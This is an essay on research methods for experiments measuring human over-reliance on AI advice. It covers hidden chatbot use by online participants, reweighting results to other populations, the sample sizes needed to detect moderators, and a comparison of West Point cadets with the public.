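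Xu and Malkin found less AI use on Prolific in a five-minute survey about drones, which they ran in July and August 2025. They looked mainly for people who copied survey questions or repeatedly pasted text from elsewhere. They flagged 8% of 50 Prolific participants, and none of another 50 whom they had asked to avoid AI. On Mechanical Turk they flagged 83.7%.

The drop from 8% to zero is encouraging but not statistically significant, since it amounts to four people. If 5% of participants had still been using AI, a sample of 50 would contain no users about 8% of the time. The method also misses anyone who reads a chatbot's answer and types it in. That matters for experiments on over-reliance, where participants often click an option and have nothing to paste. All the Prolific participants, including the four flagged, denied using a language model.

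### How hidden use distorts the result

Suppose that 50% of people answer a question correctly alone and 80% do with a helpful AI, a benefit of 30 points. If a fifth of the group meant to work alone secretly use an equally good chatbot, that group's accuracy rises to 56%. The measured benefit shrinks to 24 points. If some people in the AI group also ignore the AI, the benefit shrinks further:

measured effect = true effect × (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the no-AI group)

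The formula assumes that the hidden chatbot helps as much as the one the researchers provide, and that access to AI makes no difference to people who don't use it.

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina through survey panels to do a business writing task, and gave about half of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant. They told everyone to stay on the study's page, recorded who left it, and saved each draft every minute to catch sudden blocks of new text. They estimated that 84% of the group given the assistant used it and that 13% of the other group used AI against the rules.

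The measured effect of access to the assistant was about 71% of the effect of actually using AI. Among less educated participants, access raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations. Dividing this by the 70-percentage-point difference in AI use in that group gives an effect of about 1.77 standard deviations for use itself.

Hidden use can have the opposite effect in a study of over-reliance, because the researcher's AI is deliberately wrong while the participant's own chatbot may be right. Suppose again that 50% of people are right alone and 30% are right after seeing a planted wrong answer, so the true harm is 20 points. If a fifth of the comparison group secretly use a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, the measured harm rises to 26 points and the estimate of s from 40% to 46%.

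Participants who see a planted wrong answer may also use their own chatbot. If it corrects the error, they will seem less over-reliant than they are. If it makes the same error, they will seem to have followed the researcher's AI when they followed their own. A researcher who doesn't know how many people in each group used a chatbot can't tell whether this hidden use raised or lowered measured over-reliance.

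### Designs that separate the setting from the person

To separate the two influences, a researcher needs to vary the setting and the population independently. Suppose Prolific participants and nurses do the same task, and the researcher randomly gives half of each group a bonus for accuracy. These invented results show the share of wrong answers they accept:

| | Fixed fee | Bonus for accuracy |
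|---|---|---|
| Prolific participants | 60% | 45% |
| Nurses | 50% | 35% |

Prolific participants on a fixed fee and nurses who had something to lose differ by 25 points. The full table shows that 10 of those points come from the people and 15 from the bonus. Someone who compared only those two groups might attribute the whole gap to the people. The full table would also show whether a bonus changes one group more than the other, which a study of only Prolific participants or only nurses could not.

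Even without access to the target population, researchers can measure how much the setting contributes to over-reliance. They can put the same people in two settings, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did with the two bonuses, or randomly assign people from one pool to different settings. They should change one feature at a time. In an experiment from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a 20-cent bonus combined with immediate feedback raised the rejection of faulty advice from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Because the bonus and the feedback were introduced together, this result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the money.

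Researchers need different precautions against hidden chatbot use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends defining in advance what counts as following the rules, then checking that one group used AI and the other did not. Bo and colleagues chose tasks that outside tools could not easily solve, such as estimating the number of beans in a photographed jar when many of them were hidden. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers blocked the main AI sites for the group without AI and turned off the AI features in that group's search engine.

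Researchers can't easily block AI sites on a Prolific participant's own computer, and the participant could still use a phone. Supervising people in a laboratory would address both problems, but it would also make them more aware of being watched. A researcher could randomly assign people to do the same task online or in a laboratory, but a difference between the two groups could come from either hidden AI use or supervision. Adding a second online group that is asked directly not to use AI would help separate these two causes, provided the request changes what people do.

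## Estimating a result for a different population

Many researchers measure traits such as familiarity with language models, although the third premise of the argument about Prolific is that they neither measure such traits nor correct for them. Some, including Mishra and colleagues, also adjust their main statistical model for these traits. This adjustment compares displays among people with similar traits. It does not correct for an unusual sample, because the result still describes the mix of people who took part.

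To estimate over-reliance in a different population, researchers need a separate figure for each group of people. They can then average these figures, weighting each by that group's share of the new population. Statisticians call this reweighting.

### How reweighting works

The formula is a weighted average:

over-reliance in the target population = sum over all groups of (over-reliance in the group × the group's share of the target population)

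Suppose, with invented numbers, that people with low familiarity with language models accept 20% of wrong answers, people with middling familiarity 35%, and people with high familiarity 25%. The total then depends on how many of each there are:

| Population | Low familiarity | Middling | High | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific sample | 10% | 30% | 60% | 27.5% |
| General public | 50% | 35% | 15% | 26% |
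| Staff at a company that has just adopted a chatbot | 20% | 70% | 10% | 31% |

For the public, estimated over-reliance is 0.50 × 20 + 0.35 × 35 + 0.15 × 25, or 26%. The public has five times the sample's share of people with low familiarity, yet its over-reliance is only 1.5 points lower. The staff have twice the sample's share, but their over-reliance is 3.5 points higher than the sample's because most of them are in the middle group, which accepts the most errors. Applying the sample's result to another population can therefore be only slightly inaccurate even when familiarity differs greatly, and researchers can't tell how inaccurate it is until they know how often each group accepts errors.

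The same formula can estimate the average effect of an interface change. If a warning label lowers over-reliance by 2 points in the low group, 10 in the middle group and 5 in the high group, the average reduction is 6.2 points in the sample, about 5.3 among the public and 7.9 among the staff.

Reweighting makes estimates less precise. Suppose 300 people take part and each sees one wrong answer. Only 30 of them have low familiarity, but that group makes up half of the public, so each of the 30 counts as five people. Each of the 180 people with high familiarity counts as a quarter of a person. The 95% margin of error rises from about 5 percentage points for the sample to about 8 for the public.

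Correcting for several traits at once is harder. Dividing a sample of 300 people by three levels each of familiarity, topic knowledge and trust makes 27 groups with about 11 people each on average, and some groups would probably be empty. Researchers can instead weight participants so that the sample's average on each trait matches the population's, but this works only if the traits affect over-reliance in a fairly simple way.

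Analysts also need to know how common each trait is in the target population, from a survey that asked the same question as the study. An analyst using Kim and colleagues' data, for example, would first have to match the study's five-point scale for frequency of use to the answers in a Pew or Ipsos survey. Population figures for topic knowledge are even harder to find because few surveys test what the public knows about the subject of a particular experiment.

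### What has to be true for reweighting to work

A reweighted figure is reliable only if the sample includes every group in the target population, the researchers have measured all the traits that matter, and the setting is the same.

Many Prolific studies deliberately exclude certain people. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which 240 Prolific participants waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for a chatbot's replies. All of them had said they used an AI assistant at least once a month for tasks such as writing or making decisions. In early 2026, about half of American adults never used a chatbot, and weighting can't make the sample represent them because it includes none of them.

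In the invented example, if the sample had no one with low familiarity, the researchers would know only that the other two groups contribute 16 percentage points to the public's over-reliance. People with low familiarity are half the public and could accept anywhere from none to all of the wrong answers, so the public's figure could be between 16% and 66%. To narrow that range, the researchers would have to guess how this group behaves or recruit people from it.

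It is harder to check whether researchers have measured all the traits that matter. For example, someone who takes paid surveys every day but has never opened a chatbot may be avoiding AI, while a non-user elsewhere may have had no occasion to try it. If the first person avoids AI out of distrust, the two could respond differently to a chatbot's wrong answer, even though they report the same familiarity with AI.

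The questionnaire may also omit other relevant traits. Jones and colleagues found that people with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking hard, were best at resisting a persuasive adviser. Krefeld-Schwalb, Johnson and Sugerman, in *Using Cognitive Variables to Explain Why Effect Sizes Differ*, list four traits that researchers usually leave out: attentiveness, experience, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and accumulated knowledge. Prolific's entry checks and approval ratings probably select for attentiveness, so a sample could match the public on familiarity, topic knowledge and trust but still be unusually attentive.

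Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested how well such corrections work. They used 680 studies from 65 sites, drawn from two projects in which many laboratories ran the same psychology experiments. For each pair of sites, they adjusted one site's result for traits such as age, gender, education, income and political views, then checked how well it predicted the other site's result. Adjustment often failed to bring the estimate closer to that result. The ranges that should have contained the other site's result 95% of the time did so less often, and sometimes did worse than unadjusted ranges. Jin and colleagues also cite research on welfare-to-work programmes in which differences in measured traits explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

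These projects mostly adjusted for demographic traits. Adjusting for familiarity with AI might work better in a study of AI, but there is some reason for doubt. When Pauketat and colleagues compared Prolific participants with an Ipsos sample, demographics and experience with AI together explained little of the difference in attitudes, and adjusting for them would have widened the difference for most attitudes.

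Jin and colleagues suggest a way to allow for differences in results that reweighting doesn't explain. They compared sites' traits and results in standard deviations, and found that the unexplained difference in results was usually no larger than the difference in traits. If Prolific participants differ from the public by half a standard deviation on measured traits, and people's acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the reweighted figure of 26% could be about 12 points too high or too low, in addition to the ordinary margin of error.

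Even that allowance may be too small when moving from Prolific to the whole public, because the people are recruited differently. Jin and colleagues warn that their rule suits laboratories that try to run the same study on similar people, and may fail when recruitment changes, for example from students in one study to middle-aged people in another.

Reweighting also doesn't correct for differences in setting. Even if a researcher reweighted the results with feedback from the experiments by Jones and colleagues to match the public perfectly, those results would still underestimate over-reliance on a consistently wrong assistant among people who never find out that it was wrong.

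### Why moderators need large samples

To reweight the effect of a warning label or a list of sources, researchers need to know whether the effect differs between groups. Finding that out takes far more participants than measuring the average effect.

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains the main reason. An interaction is a difference between two effects, such as the benefit of sources to regular chatbot users minus their benefit to everyone else. If each group is half the sample, each group's effect has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) about 1.4 times that of the average effect. Subtracting one effect from the other multiplies the standard error by about 1.4 again, so the difference has twice the standard error of the average effect. Halving it to match the average effect's takes four times as many people.

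The difference between groups is also usually smaller than the average effect, which raises the number again. Suppose 300 people are just enough to detect an average benefit of 10 points:

| Benefit in each group | Difference to detect | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 5 points | 10 points | 1,200 |
| 12.5 and 7.5 points | 5 points | 4,800 |
| 11 and 9 points | 2 points | 30,000 |

The 16 in the title comes from assuming that the difference is half the size of the average effect, as in the middle row. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a multiple of about four, which is correct only if the difference is as large as the average effect. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, starts from a study that found an effect in one group. If 100 people were enough for that study, showing that the effect is 70% smaller in another group requires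 800 people.

Unequal groups require even larger samples. If only 10% of participants have low familiarity, the required sample in the middle row rises from 4,800 to more than 13,000. Most Prolific experiments on over-reliance have a few hundred participants. A study with 300 people and a standard 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have only about an 11% chance of detecting a difference between the groups' effects that is half as large. If it found no moderator, that would be very weak evidence that none exists.

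Small studies can also produce false moderators. A researcher who tries enough ways of dividing participants will eventually find a significant difference by chance. Researchers also often make the mistake of concluding that sources help only regular users because the effect of sources was significant in that group (p = .03) and not in the other (p = .15). The two effects could be almost the same size, so the researcher has to test the difference between them.

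Differences between groups in the level of over-reliance are easier to detect than differences in the effect of a label. If the two groups are the same size, showing that regular users accept wrong answers 10 percentage points less often than other people takes about as many participants as showing that a label has an average effect of 10 points. Researchers can therefore often reweight the level to match another population when they have far too few participants to reweight an effect.

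### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) is a rare test of whether measured traits explain a difference in over-reliance between two populations. In May 2025, the researchers gave the aircraft identification task from Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with the 702 survey participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

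The main analysis covers only the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's answer against a guide to the aircraft's features.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Average AI background, from 0 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Average trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
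| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The rates of 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public understate over-reliance because they include trials in which the AI was right and nobody could be misled. The rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public cover only trials with wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted these two rates for trust in AI, AI background, practice accuracy, age and sex. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

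None of the five traits significantly predicted who followed wrong advice, and adjusting for them barely changed the gap between the cadets and the public. About half of the advice was wrong, so the unadjusted rates must also have been roughly 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public. A researcher who had only the public's results and reweighted them to match the cadets on these traits would probably have predicted a rate of about 18% for the cadets. The hump-shaped curve from the original survey would not have helped either, because the cadets' average AI background was close to the level at which that curve predicts the most switching.

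Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets more careful, but say they can't prove it. The two groups differed in many other ways:

- The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after three years in which AI use grew quickly.
- The public sample came from nine countries, and the cadets attended one American academy.
- Women made up 57% of the public sample and 28% of the cadets.
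- More cadets studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics (59%, compared with 36%).
- The cadets answered an email from their course director and received a small amount of course credit for taking part.

Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little, because the task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. But they attribute some of the cadets' greater AI background to the tools that appeared between the two surveys. People who had seen chatbots make confident mistakes might have become more cautious about any AI, and the background index did not measure whether people had seen such mistakes.

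The cadets were also better at the task, and adjusting for practice accuracy may have removed only part of this advantage. Practice consisted of just five rounds with two options each, so a person who guessed every time would get at least four right about 19% of the time. The practice score therefore cannot fully separate skilled people from lucky ones. Some of the gap could reflect the cadets' skill at recognising aircraft, even though practice accuracy did not significantly predict over-reliance.

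The similar rates of rejecting correct advice seem to rule out that the cadets simply ignored the AI, but the measure is questionable. Kahn and colleagues say they included only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, yet the totals of 516 and 1,592 are about what all the easier rounds with AI advice would add up to. They also counted people as following advice only if they switched answers. If the totals do include rounds in which the AI agreed with the first answer, people who were right and kept their answer in those rounds were counted as rejecting correct advice. The rates would then be weak evidence of how willing either group was to accept a correction.

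The two groups also responded differently to information about the adviser. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told it had been extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Among the young people in the public sample, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. A study of only those young people might have missed an effect that appeared among the cadets and in the full adult sample of the original survey.

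The comparison shows that two groups of similar age and education can differ greatly in over-reliance for reasons that a questionnaire on AI background and trust does not capture. It does not directly test whether findings from Prolific apply to other populations, because the public sample did not come from Prolific.

### Survey experiments repeated on national samples

Other survey experiments provide more encouraging evidence. Researchers have run many of them on both a convenience sample (people who are easy to recruit online) and a national probability sample. In 2015, Mullinix and colleagues did this for 20 experiments, using workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk as the convenience sample. Effects that were large in one sample tended to be large in the other, with a correlation of 0.75.

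*Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) investigated why the results matched so well. One explanation is that effects vary between people, but not in ways related to who joins Mechanical Turk. The other is that most people respond in much the same way, so it hardly matters who takes part.

Researchers compared 27 pairs of experiments, each pair run on two different samples. Most tested how information or arguments change social and political attitudes. For each pair, the researchers estimated the effect separately by age, education, gender, race, political views and party, which gave 393 comparisons between the same kind of people in the two samples. The effects differed significantly in 59 comparisons, or 15%, when chance alone would produce about 20. The two samples never showed significant effects in opposite directions.

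Within each experiment, the effects on different groups were mostly close to the average. Groups that seemed to respond more strongly in the national sample did not usually do so on Mechanical Turk, which suggests that much of the apparent variation was random. Coppock and colleagues conclude that the samples gave similar results mainly because people responded alike. The *Errata* to their paper reduce the data analysed from the 101,745 responses reported in its summary to 69,599 observations, but leave every estimate unchanged.

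If experiments on AI reliance work the same way, a source list that helps Prolific participants should help most other people about as much. However, there are several reasons to be less confident that results on AI reliance generalize.

First, the agreement is between effects, such as how much a change to an interface alters over-reliance. Many claims are instead about how much people over-rely, which can differ greatly even between samples that respond similarly to an interface.

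Coppock and colleagues also had no data on familiarity with AI, trust in it or knowledge of the subject. Even if men and women respond alike to a political argument, that is little reason to expect radiologists and the public to respond alike to an AI's reading of an X-ray. In 2014, Krupnikov and Levine studied experiments whose effects they expected to differ between groups. The correlation between Mechanical Turk and another sample in those experiments was only 0.41.

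Studies of AI have found some differences of this kind. People responded differently to an AI's probabilities depending on how much they said they knew about animals. Radiologists gained much less from AI than the Prolific participants in the age-guessing study, although the tasks were different. But when students and Prolific participants received feedback, an assistant's track record affected both groups in the same direction.

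Researchers also disagree about how much effects vary between populations in general. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues tested text-based interventions on more than 11,000 people from ten online panels and one in-person sample, and found large differences in the effects. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (2024) reports that differences between populations tend to be small compared with those caused by study design and data analysis. Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson (2025) reply in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations* that researchers can't measure differences between populations by comparing similar ones.

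The choice of evidence may explain much of this disagreement. Laboratories that repeat one another's studies often recruit similar people, such as students in rich countries, which would make population differences look small. The 11-panel study seems to have deliberately used varied panels and interventions with large expected effects, which would make the differences look large. How well findings on AI reliance apply elsewhere probably depends on the target population. A Prolific sample is much closer to American chatbot users in experience with AI than it is to hospital doctors in medical knowledge.

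### What a single study can do

A researcher with a limited budget can't measure every moderator, but recruiting people who rarely or never use AI would remove one of the largest gaps. In the invented example, a sample of 300 that matched the public's familiarity with AI would include 150 people with low familiarity instead of 30. The margin of error for the public estimate would fall from about 8 points to 5, without any weighting.

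Prolific's filters can help find people who don't use AI, but these participants may differ from non-users elsewhere. A researcher could recruit a smaller group of non-users from another source, such as a probability panel, and give them the same task. If both groups accept about the same share of wrong answers, the Prolific participants are probably a reasonable substitute. If they don't, the groups differ in a way that reweighting for familiarity with AI would not correct for.

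The only good way to draw conclusions about professionals is to test some. Raees and Papangelis argue that experiments on crowdworkers give only a general picture of how people make decisions with AI, and they recommend measuring reliance among people who work in the field. The group does not need to be very large if the difference in over-reliance is large. To detect a gap like the one between 18% and 8%, each group needs to give about 180 independent responses to wrong advice. More are needed if each person gives several, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

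Testing both groups in the same months, with the same instructions and comparable incentives, would avoid the main problems of the West Point comparison. Recording first answers would show whether the specialists were harder to mislead or knew more at the start. One specialist group can't represent all specialists, but it can show whether the Prolific figure is roughly right or far off for that group.

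*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring participants' AI literacy and expertise with a performance test as well as self-ratings. It recommends doing this before assigning participants to conditions, because using an AI during the experiment can change their answers. For example, someone who has just struggled with a chatbot may rate their understanding of AI lower than they would have beforehand. The guidelines also advise researchers to choose in advance which groups they will compare, and to state when a study is too small for those comparisons.

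The guidelines also set a stricter standard of evidence for new claims about the effects of AI: p < .005 instead of the usual .05. This reduces false positives but requires about 70% more participants for the same chance of detecting an effect. A team that can afford only 500 participants may have to choose between meeting that standard for the average effect and recruiting enough non-users to estimate their over-reliance. Nobody has tested whether following the guidelines as a whole produces better research.

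The advice on scope takes almost no effort to follow. Researchers should define the target population separately from the sample, report how well the two match, and say where readers should not apply the findings. The guidelines' template for stating a result includes the population, task, comparison, effect size with its confidence interval, and study period.

In a single-session experiment in August 2024, Kim and colleagues found that adding sources to a bare answer lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points. The participants were American adults on Prolific who had completed at least 100 tasks, and they answered hard factual questions with an AI that was right half the time. Applying the result to people who don't use chatbots, or who know the subject well, requires more evidence.
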